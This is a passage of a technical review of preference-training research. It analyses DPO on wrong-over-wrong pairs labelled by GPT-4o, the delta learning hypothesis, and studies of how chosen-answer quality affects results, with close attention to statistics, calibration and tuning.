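Yao and colleagues first measured how well GPT-4o ranks wrong answers, then used its judgements to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. Each run used 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs from one task, and they tested the trained model on held-out questions from the same task. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed at low precision and trains small matrices added to them.

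The pairs came either from Llama-3-8B's own wrong answers or from a mixture of wrong answers by Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers labelled each set in four ways. In the first, GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, with the order check. In the second and third, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers kept either the half or the tenth of the pairs with the widest score gaps. The fourth used the closeness score, so every label was correct by definition. Across four tasks, this made 32 runs.

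### Three headline gains from three setups

Each cell gives the average closeness of the wrong answers, then the accuracy, then the ECE. Training should raise the first two and lower the third.

| Answers | Labels | Crosswords | Biographies | COM2 | Shortest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | None | 0.466 / 0.555 / 0.235 | 0.532 / 0.027 / 0.576 | 0.312 / 0.669 / 0.053 | 0.750 / 0.142 / 0.649 |
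| Own | Pairwise, order check | 0.475 / 0.627 / 0.096 | 0.670 / 0.059 / 0.500 | 0.326 / 0.690 / 0.049 | 0.806 / 0.179 / 0.493 |
| Own | Scores, widest half | 0.529 / 0.597 / 0.251 | 0.661 / 0.043 / 0.580 | 0.325 / 0.660 / 0.039 | 0.800 / 0.203 / 0.551 |
| Own | Scores, widest tenth | 0.532 / 0.584 / 0.315 | 0.682 / 0.075 / 0.561 | 0.357 / 0.681 / 0.020 | 0.847 / 0.292 / 0.578 |
| Own | Closeness score | 0.529 / 0.576 / 0.279 | 0.695 / 0.108 / 0.440 | 0.330 / 0.689 / 0.064 | 0.846 / 0.182 / 0.596 |
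| Mixed | Pairwise, order check | 0.533 / 0.574 / 0.201 | 0.634 / 0.075 / 0.535 | 0.355 / 0.698 / 0.048 | 0.832 / 0.192 / 0.538 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest half | 0.528 / 0.590 / 0.175 | 0.619 / 0.065 / 0.523 | 0.329 / 0.669 / 0.067 | 0.827 / 0.221 / 0.585 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest tenth | 0.520 / 0.565 / 0.273 | 0.687 / 0.129 / 0.560 | 0.346 / 0.677 / 0.065 | 0.843 / 0.303 / 0.522 |
| Mixed | Closeness score | 0.537 / 0.581 / 0.185 | 0.691 / 0.086 / 0.472 | 0.328 / 0.697 / 0.067 | 0.832 / 0.226 / 0.474 |

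The paper's introduction gives gains of up to 9.0 points in closeness, 7.0 in accuracy and 9.4 in ECE. Averaging each row's changes over the four tasks shows where these figures come from:

| Answers | Labels | Closeness | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own | Pairwise, order check | +0.054 | +0.041 | **−0.094** |
| Own | Scores, widest half | +0.064 | +0.028 | −0.023 |
| Own | Scores, widest tenth | **+0.090** | +0.060 | −0.010 |
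| Own | Closeness score | +0.085 | +0.041 | −0.034 |
| Mixed | Pairwise, order check | +0.074 | +0.037 | −0.048 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest half | +0.061 | +0.038 | −0.041 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest tenth | +0.084 | **+0.070** | −0.023 |
| Mixed | Closeness score | +0.082 | +0.049 | −0.079 |

The three headline figures come from three different setups. The setup with the best closeness lowered ECE by only about one point on average, and raised it by eight points on crosswords. Across all eight setups, closeness improved by an average of 7.4 points, accuracy by 4.5 and ECE by 4.4. Two of the eight took their labels from the closeness score, which a developer without an answer key could not use. Without those two, the average improvements are 7.1, 4.5 and 4.0 points.

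Closeness rose in all 32 runs. Accuracy rose in 30, stayed level in one and fell in one. ECE got worse in nine runs, all of which used labels from scores or from the closeness score. Pairwise comparison with the order check improved all three measures on all four tasks, with both sources of answers, although it never gave the largest average gain in closeness or accuracy.

The accuracy gains also came mostly from two tasks, shortest paths and biographies. In the setup with the best average, accuracy rose by 16.1 points on shortest paths, 10.2 on biographies, 1.0 on crosswords and 0.8 on COM2, so the first two account for about 94% of the total gain. Yao and colleagues suggest that these open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions with a few fixed wrong options. They are also the two tasks on which Llama-3-8B was weakest. The published accuracies are consistent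 with ten sampled answers per test question. On that basis, correct answers rose from 54 to 115 out of 380 on shortest paths, and from about 17 to about 81 out of 630 on biographies.

### Confidence on shortest paths

The ECE figures depend on an unusual confidence signal, which Yao and colleagues computed from the negative log-likelihood of the answer. They also used this quantity to rank answers by token probability. In one of their examples, the model gives the same wrong route before and after training, and the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.255 to 0.373. Values this small for a long worked solution must be per-token averages, which correspond to an average token probability of about 0.77 before training and 0.69 after.

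This signal measures how predictable the wording is. A model can write a standard explanation of a shortest-path algorithm with high probability at every token and still add up the weights wrongly. The signal also varies much less between tasks than accuracy does. If the untrained model was overconfident in every confidence group, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 0.79 on crosswords (accuracy 0.555), 0.60 on biographies (accuracy 0.027) and 0.79 on shortest paths (accuracy 0.142). The low ECE on COM2 may be partly a coincidence, since the model answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly and typical token probabilities were also close to two-thirds.

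The same sum shows what happened to confidence when Llama-3-8B trained on its own shortest-path answers:

| Labels | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.142 | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| Pairwise, order check | 0.179 | 0.493 | 0.67 |
| Scores, widest half | 0.203 | 0.551 | 0.75 |
| Scores, widest tenth | 0.292 | 0.578 | 0.87 |
| Closeness score | 0.182 | 0.596 | 0.78 |

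With the widest tenth of score gaps, ECE fell by 7 points, but only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Accuracy rose by 15 points, so mean confidence must have risen by about 8. With pairwise labels, accuracy rose by less than 4 points and confidence fell by about 12, so most of the drop in ECE came from lower confidence.

Across the six shortest-path setups with GPT-4o's labels, average ECE fell by 0.105 and average accuracy rose by 0.090. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about 86% of the improvement in ECE.

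The type of label affected confidence fairly consistently. On crosswords, biographies and shortest paths, implied confidence rose in all six runs with the widest tenth of score gaps and fell in five of the six runs with pairwise labels. On crosswords with the model's own answers, training on the widest tenth raised implied confidence from 0.79 to 0.90 but accuracy by only 3 points, which explains the eight-point rise in ECE. Yao and colleagues suggest the margin filter harms calibration because it removes difficult comparisons. The training settings may also have contributed, because the researchers searched over learning rates and tried one, three or five passes through the data. More passes or a higher learning rate can push probabilities further from where they started.

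The paper reports neither AUROC nor a Brier score for these models, so the results do not show whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Closeness when the set of wrong answers changes

The closeness column averages only over answers that are still wrong, and training changes which answers those are. For example, the untrained model got about 14 out of 100 shortest-path answers right, and the 86 wrong ones had an average closeness of 0.75. Suppose that training corrects 15 of those wrong answers and leaves the other 71 unchanged.

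If the 15 corrected answers were near misses with a closeness of 0.9, the average for the remaining wrong answers would fall to (86 × 0.75 − 15 × 0.9)/71, or 0.72. If they were poor answers with a closeness of 0.3, the average would rise to 0.85, even though the remaining wrong answers had not changed. The real model's closeness rose to 0.847 when it gained 15 points of accuracy. Its remaining errors may have become much smaller or hardly changed, depending on which answers it corrected.

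One remedy is to count each correct answer as 1 and average over all answers. For shortest paths, this score rises from 0.786 to 0.892 with the widest tenth of gaps and the model's own answers, so the answers improved overall. On crosswords, the widest tenth did much better than pairwise comparison when only wrong answers were counted, with a closeness of 0.532 against 0.475. Over all answers, the two are nearly equal at 0.805 and 0.804, up from 0.762 before training, because pairwise labels produced more crosswords that were fully correct.

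The averages over tasks also combine scores that measure different things. A hundredth of a point is a small change in route weight on one task and a small change in another model's plausibility estimate on COM2, so the average of the two has no clear unit.

### Small test sets and a single seed

Yao and colleagues put about a tenth of their questions in each test set, which left about 62 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for shortest paths. Ten sampled answers per question reduce the noise from sampling but do not make up for having few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, as

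$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $K$ the number of answers to each, $x$ the model's chance of getting a question right, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between answers to the same question. More answers shrink only the second term.

For the untrained model on shortest paths, the standard error is 0.018 if all 380 answers are independent, and 0.057 if the ten answers to each question are always all right or all wrong. The true value lies between the two. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is evenly spread, differences between questions make up a third of the variance. Assuming the same share here gives a standard error of 0.036.

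The trained and untrained models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise because a hard question is likely to be hard for both. If the two models' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 15-point gain is about 4.5 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that a simple rule predicts the noise in such comparisons well. The rule gives a slightly smaller standard error of about 3.5 points if we assume the balance of question noise and answer noise that Wang measured on a mathematics test. The gain on shortest paths is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

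The gains on the multiple-choice tasks are harder to tell from noise. The same two methods give standard errors of roughly 3 to 4.5 points on crosswords and COM2. The largest of the 16 gains there was 7.2 points, about two standard errors, and the other 15 were at most 4.2 points.

The standard error for accuracy averaged over the four tasks is between 1.5 and 2 points, so the overall average gain of 4.5 points is unlikely to be pure chance. The setups' average gains ranged from 2.8 to 7.0 points, a spread of about 4 points, but noise alone would typically produce a spread of 3 to 4 points among eight equally good setups. There is therefore little reason to think that the best setup would win again on new questions. Its gain would also likely be smaller if the experiment were repeated, because it was picked as the highest of eight results.

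Even these error estimates are probably too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The error estimates also leave out variation between training runs, because Yao and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

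The search for training settings added more randomness. It compared 81 combinations of learning rate, schedule, weight decay and training length, with three options for each. The validation sets were as small as the test sets, and 38 questions are too few to reliably identify the best of 81 combinations. Some of the differences between setups may therefore reflect lucky or unlucky choices of settings, although choosing them on separate questions does not inflate the test scores.

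ECE is also less reliable in small samples. Because it adds up absolute gaps, it counts chance fluctuations in each confidence group as miscalibration, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that using more groups can make the estimate worse, since each group then contains fewer answers.

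By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 on COM2, assuming 620 independent answers, two-thirds of them right, and confidence values that fall in four groups. If answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, the expected ECE is nearer 0.06. Every ECE in the COM2 column lies between 0.020 and 0.067, so the column provides almost no evidence that calibration improved or worsened. Four of the nine runs in which ECE rose are in this column.

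### Label accuracy and the source of the answers

Correct labels, taken from the closeness score, helped only slightly more than GPT-4o's partly wrong ones in these runs. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points both in the six setups with GPT-4o's labels and in the two with correct labels. Correct labels improved closeness by 8.4 points, against 7.1 for GPT-4o's, and ECE by 5.6, against 4.0. The comparison is not entirely fair to the correct labels, because they had no margin filter and so included pairs with almost no difference between the answers.

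Yao and colleagues also correlated label accuracy with improvement across the 32 runs and found correlations of 0.26 for closeness, 0.002 for accuracy and −0.013 for ECE. They conclude that the benefit is not sensitive to label accuracy, except on biographies, where better labels clearly went with larger gains. With 32 points, however, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true value between about −0.35 and 0.35. Noise in the measured gains also pulls the correlation towards zero, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link.

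If the link is weak, some of the benefit may have little to do with which answer was less wrong. Training on thousands of answers to one kind of question could change how long the model's solutions are, how it lays out its steps or how reliably it ends with a usable answer. Runs with random or reversed labels would separate these effects from the effect of the ranking, but none of the eight setups included them. On the two multiple-choice tasks, the researchers did check whether the model was merely favouring one option by measuring precision and recall, which moved closely with accuracy.

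The source of the answers also made little difference. Under GPT-4o's labels, the model's own answers gave average gains of 6.9 points in closeness, 4.3 in accuracy and 4.2 in ECE, and the mixed answers gave 7.3, 4.8 and 3.7. For score-based labels limited to the half of pairs with the widest gaps, Yao and colleagues' results table shows that mixing raised the accuracy gain from 2.8 points to 3.8, or by about 38%. In their text, however, they write that mixing reduced this gain by 28.9%, and suggest that learning from one's own mistakes may matter more.

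With every kind of GPT-4o label, training on Llama-3-8B's own answers gave higher accuracy than training on mixed answers for crosswords, but lower accuracy for biographies and shortest paths. Answers from stronger models may help most where Llama-3-8B's own are poor, though most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

### DPO and four alternatives on shortest paths

Yao and colleagues repeated the shortest-path experiment with IPO, SimPO, ORPO and SPPO, using both sources of answers and the three kinds of GPT-4o label. SimPO collapsed in all six setups and IPO in four. ORPO and SPPO left the model worse than it was before training. DPO raised closeness by an average of 7.6 points and accuracy by 9.0. The researchers conclude that the other methods are sensitive to noise in the labels and recommend DPO for its stability.

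The comparison was unequal because the researchers tuned only DPO. They searched over training settings for the main experiments and the right-over-wrong ones, and they say that the alternatives could not be used without tuning. While developing SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied between methods and greatly affected the results. They warned that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines.

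Copying DPO's settings to another method does not make the test fair, since the same symbol can have a different meaning in each loss. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the differences in its loss are much smaller than DPO's and need a larger $\beta$. *GAW-PO* (2026) used 0.1 for DPO and 10 for SimPO. In IPO, $\beta$ sets the target gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 in the notation of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) and 10 in that of Wu and colleagues.

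Published recommendations do not settle which training settings to use either. According to *GAW-PO*, the original IPO paper gives no recipe for language models, and a model trained with SimPO's recommended learning rate did not learn until the researchers doubled the rate. *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds that SimPO is sensitive to its settings partly because $\beta$ changes both the overall strength of the updates and the relative weight of easy and difficult pairs. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that ORPO's original learning rate badly damaged results on mathematics. With a rate sixteen times lower, ORPO reached 79.0% on GSM8K, the best result of any method on one of the study's sets of training data.

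The methods' scores can be much closer when each method is tuned. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO scored almost the same at their best settings, and SimPO did better than DPO across the other settings tried. SimPO's collapse in all six setups is therefore more likely to reflect poor settings than a general weakness.

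Label noise could still have contributed to the collapse of the four alternatives. The researchers could have tested this directly by training the alternatives on the shortest-path pairs, which already had correct labels from the closeness score, but they used only GPT-4o's labels in the comparison.

### Adding correct answers

The experiments so far discarded every correct answer, which required an answer key. A developer who has a key can build right-over-wrong pairs instead. Yao and colleagues tested these pairs alone and in an equal mixture with wrong-over-wrong pairs. They left out biographies, which have no single correct answer. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE. The wrong-over-wrong pairs use pairwise labels.

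| Answers | Training pairs | Crosswords | COM2 | Shortest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | None | 0.555 / 0.235 | 0.669 / 0.053 | 0.142 / 0.649 |
| Own | Wrong-over-wrong | 0.627 / 0.096 | 0.690 / 0.049 | 0.179 / 0.493 |
| Own | Half of each | 0.706 / 0.065 | 0.705 / 0.057 | 0.179 / 0.493 |
| Own | Right-over-wrong | 0.805 / 0.079 | 0.692 / 0.029 | 0.153 / 0.652 |
| Mixed | Wrong-over-wrong | 0.574 / 0.201 | 0.698 / 0.048 | 0.192 / 0.538 |
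| Mixed | Half of each | 0.705 / 0.053 | 0.658 / 0.091 | 0.218 / 0.493 |
| Mixed | Right-over-wrong | 0.787 / 0.110 | 0.711 / 0.183 | 0.268 / 0.537 |

Correct answers made the largest difference on crosswords. Training on right-over-wrong pairs from the model's own answers raised accuracy by 25 points, far beyond the noise, while the best wrong-over-wrong run raised it by 7. On shortest paths, the same kind of right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 15 for the wrong-over-wrong pairs with the widest 10% of score gaps.

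A likely reason is that Llama-3-8B seldom solved a shortest-path problem. On its own, it could produce right-over-wrong pairs only from questions it sometimes solved. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also supplied correct answers, right-over-wrong training gained about 13 points. So wrong-over-wrong pairs may be most useful when a model rarely succeeds and no stronger model is available.

Right-over-wrong pairs from mixed answers gave the largest average accuracy gain across the three tasks, 13 points. Yao and colleagues report the largest fall in ECE, 10.7 points, for the equal mixture of pairs from the model's own answers. They suggest that preference training harmed calibration in earlier work because it lacked wrong-over-wrong pairs.

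The evidence for that suggestion is thin. The 10.7-point figure depends on a shortest-path result that matches the wrong-over-wrong result on all three measures, including a closeness of 0.806. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match exactly, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The next-best mixture, which used closeness labels and mixed answers, lowered ECE by 10.3 points. Wrong-over-wrong pairs alone, with pairwise labels and the model's own answers, lowered it by 10.0 on the same three tasks. Adding correct answers therefore made almost no difference to the best ECE result, though it raised accuracy. Right-over-wrong training also lowered mean ECE in this experiment, by 5.9 points with the model's own answers and 3.6 with mixed ones, although ECE on COM2 more than tripled with mixed answers.

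### New tasks and two null results

Yao and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over by giving the COM2 models questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, and giving the shortest-path models maximum-flow problems. They report average improvements of 11.8 points in closeness, 0.2 in accuracy and 2.9 in ECE. Unlike the main averages, these exclude the runs with closeness labels, and including them reduces the closeness gain to 9.8 points.

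Nearly all of that gain came from maximum flow, where closeness rose from 0.112 to an average of 0.339 while accuracy rose from 6.9% to 8.7%. On HellaSwag, closeness rose by less than 1 point and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

The closeness score for maximum flow can exaggerate such an improvement. It equals one minus the error as a share of the true flow, so it has no lower limit. If the true flow is 10, an answer of 12 scores 0.8, but an answer of 40 scores −2. A few large overestimates can therefore lower the average sharply, and a model that stops making them will score much higher without solving more problems. Training with correct labels improved closeness less than training with GPT-4o's labels, raising it only to 0.151 and 0.202. Better knowledge of which routes are shorter would not explain that pattern.

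The researchers then trained directly on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems with numerical answers. They had no closeness score for either benchmark and used GPT-4o's scores with both margin filters.

| Answers | Labels | MedMCQA accuracy / ECE | SciBench accuracy / ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | None | 0.566 / 0.083 | 0.105 / 0.634 |
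| Own | Scores, widest half | 0.565 / 0.111 | 0.095 / 0.607 |
| Own | Scores, widest tenth | 0.550 / 0.082 | 0.068 / 0.660 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest half | 0.548 / 0.083 | 0.108 / 0.591 |
| Mixed | Scores, widest tenth | 0.553 / 0.098 | 0.095 / 0.688 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight runs and rose by 0.3 points in the other. Yao and colleagues conclude that the method does not help where wrong answers have no clear order. This fits MedMCQA, where one wrong drug or diagnosis may be no closer to correct than another. In SciBench, a numerical answer can be close to the right value because of a small error or because a wrong method happened to give a similar number.

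The training settings are another possible cause. The search that tuned the main runs did not cover these two benchmarks, and the researchers list the method's sensitivity to settings as a limitation. They also did not try pairwise comparison with the order check on these benchmarks, although it was the only kind of label that improved every measure on all four main tasks. Without a closeness score, they could not check how many of GPT-4o's labels were right, so the failures could come from the labels, the settings or the tasks themselves.

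## Weak answers paired with weaker ones: how much the generator matters

Yao and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o to label their pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no judge. They paired an answer from a small model with one from an even smaller model, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs improved a model that was already about as capable as the better of the two generators.

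### The hypothesis and two controlled tests

The "delta" is the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair. According to the hypothesis, some preference pairs meet both of these conditions:

- Low absolute utility: the chosen answer is no better than what the model in training (the student) can already write, so SFT on it does harm or at best does not help.
- Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair makes the student better than the chosen answer.

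Geng and colleagues first tested this on a feature that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with three billion parameters, wrote an average of 5.9. They then trained the model on answers with fewer bold sections.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
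| SFT | 3 headings | None | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | None | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO, no gap | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the two or three headings in its examples. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer was preferred to a two-heading one instead moved it far beyond that range, until it turned almost every word into a heading. The reversed and zero-gap controls produced no increase, so the direction of the difference must have caused it. The model went this far because nothing in the pairs indicates how many headings are enough.

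The next test paired answers that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so the chosen answers were at its own level. This raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

Little of this gain came from reasoning. GSM8K rose from 83.7 to 84.2 and MATH, a set of competition problems, from 43.0 to 43.5, while BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 72.7 to 71.4. Half of the total improvement came from IFEval, which tests instruction following. Geng and colleagues also chose the training settings by GSM8K accuracy, so that score is not an independent test. The GSM8K score has a standard error of about one point, based on 1,319 test problems.

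The contrast with SFT was sharper in a pilot study on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The study excluded every answer by a model near or above the level of the Llama 3 models. SFT on the remaining chosen answers cut the 8B model's MATH score from 43.0 to 34.6, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 43.0 to 43.9.

### The Tülu 3 replication

Tülu 3 is an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family. Generating these answers took about 6% of the original computation, and not using GPT-4o to score them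 saved roughly $10,000.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | DROP | Average of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator: Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.7 | 63.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 57.5 |
| Generator: Llama 3.2 3B | 75.7 | 39.6 | 61.6 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| Generator: Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.2 | 41.6 | 45.9 | 14.1 | 45.8 |
| Student before DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
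| Student, Llama 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Student, original Tülu 3 pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 69.2 | 62.5 | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs performed about as well as the original data. Their 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers did.

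The gains were uneven across benchmarks. With the Qwen 3B pairs, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, rose by 23.9 points, more than a third of the total gain. The two mathematics tests accounted for another 28%. Scores on BBH and on DROP, which tests reasoning about short texts, hardly changed with any of the three sets of pairs.

MATH also does not meet the hypothesis's first condition, because all three chosen generators were better at it than the student. Qwen 3B scored twice as high as the student, and was still 20 points ahead after the student had trained on its answers. GSM8K is a much clearer test, because Qwen 1.5B was almost ten points worse than the student. Training the student to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to those of the 0.5B model still raised its score by 3.8 points, leaving it well above both generators.

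Geng and colleagues also found that labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling with GPT-4o changed the average score only from 63.4 to 62.9. SimPO had collapsed in every shortest-path run by Yao and colleagues, but it reached 62.4 for Geng and colleagues after they tuned its settings.

The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's average score rose as the gap in ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse: 72B answers preferred over 32B answers, and 72B over 14B. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the student's own, lowering their probabilities removes good behaviour.

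A larger model can be worse than a smaller one at some things, and a student trained on their answers can inherit the weakness. Qwen 3B was easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests. After DPO on answers from the two models, the student's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

### Two poor teachers in logistic regression

To explain these results, Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane $x$ is on. A list of weights $\theta^*$ gives the direction perpendicular to that plane. The student has weights $\theta_0$, and the two teachers have weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. A classifier's error rate is the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$, divided by 180°, so a classifier that is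 right 80% of the time is 36° away from $\theta^*$.

The better teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and the weaker one the rejected label $y_r$. Each input changes the student's weights in proportion to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. The change is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 46 inputs out of 100, and the better teacher is right on 28 of those 46, or 61%. That is much lower than the accuracy of a student who is right 80% of the time, but over many inputs the labels still favour the correct answer.

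The average update points along the difference between the teachers' directions:

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three models' angles to $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however poor both are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

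$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, \langle s, e \rangle$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Their product is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the product is usually close to zero. For an 80% student with 70% and 60% teachers, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

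The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of all three models in this example are perpendicular to one another, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for too long then lowers it towards 57%, because the student's weights come to resemble $v$. The possible gain is larger when the teachers share many of their errors, as two models from one family may well do, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction.

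The proof assumes two possible labels, a perfectly linear rule, symmetrically distributed inputs and early stopping. The claim that most teacher pairs work also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from overlapping text and often make the same mistakes.

### The chosen answer's quality against the gap

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answer matters far more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They used a reward model to score several answers to each prompt, then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. Before DPO, the starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.8 on GSM8K.

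| Change to the UltraFeedback pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer from low to best, worst answer rejected | 25.8 → 36.5 | 79.3 → 80.4 |
| Rejected answer from high to worst, best answer chosen | 33.6 → 36.5 | 79.0 → 80.4 |
| Better chosen answers, gap kept large | 24.3 → 33.0 | 80.5 → 81.2 |
| Better chosen answers, gap kept small | 21.3 → 28.4 | 78.0 → 80.8 |
| Wider gap, same high-quality chosen answers | 31.6 → 33.0 | 81.3 → 81.2 |
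| Wider gap, same slightly weaker chosen answers | 28.4 → 29.2 | 80.8 → 80.5 |

Improving the chosen answers clearly helped on the chat benchmark, and widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers added little. The mathematics scores are much less informative, because every kind of pair raised GSM8K above 76.8 and most of the differences between kinds are about the size of the standard error. Only the 2.8-point gain in the fourth row suggests that better chosen answers may also help with mathematics.

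Pan and colleagues support their conclusion with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, so the student cannot become better than the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues argue that, in general, it is unreasonable to expect much more.

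But the same formula allows for the effect Geng and colleagues found. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and that the generator of the chosen answers is right 40% of the time, the generator of the rejected answers 20% and the student 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the right answer gets a weight of (0.4/0.2) × 0.5 = 1 and the wrong one (0.6/0.8) × 0.5 = 0.375. After rescaling, the trained student is right 73% of the time, although both generators were less accurate than the student was before training. The ceiling that Pan and colleagues describe disappears when the rejected answers come from a model weaker than the student. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect, as it did with the bold headings.

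In both studies, a pair needed some gap, but widening an already large gap brought little. The results differ for chosen answers that are better than the student's own. In the 21 Qwen pairings, such answers hardly improved the average over 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues found steady gains on AlpacaEval 2. Both results could be right, since AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the 11 benchmarks and the one most sensitive to the data.

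### The student's own answers or another model's

An outside model may write better answers than the student, but those answers can be unlike anything the student would write. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources, then combined them by having Qwen2.5-72B write the first two to eight tokens of each answer and the student complete it. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of five such answers as the pair.

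On AlpacaEval 2, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 65.8 after training on Qwen's answers, 68.4 on its own and 71.9 on a combination of the two. Llama-3-8B scored 46.9, 48.1 and 50.6, in the same order. Qwen's answers had the highest reward scores but gave the worst results, so the quality of the chosen answer cannot be all that matters. For a Mistral model with little training beyond SFT, Qwen's answers worked better than its own. This may explain why outside answers worked so well for Geng and colleagues, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had also just been through SFT.

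InCo-DPO's evaluation covered only chat benchmarks, but Pan and colleagues provide a little evidence on mathematics. When they replaced 10% of their high-quality data with pairs that included the student's own answers, the GSM8K score rose from 80.8 to 82.2. When they replaced 20%, it rose to 81.9. With low-quality data, the same changes added 0.7 and 0.3 points. Yao and colleagues also found little difference between using a model's own wrong answers and using a mixture from three models.

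### When writing style gives the label away

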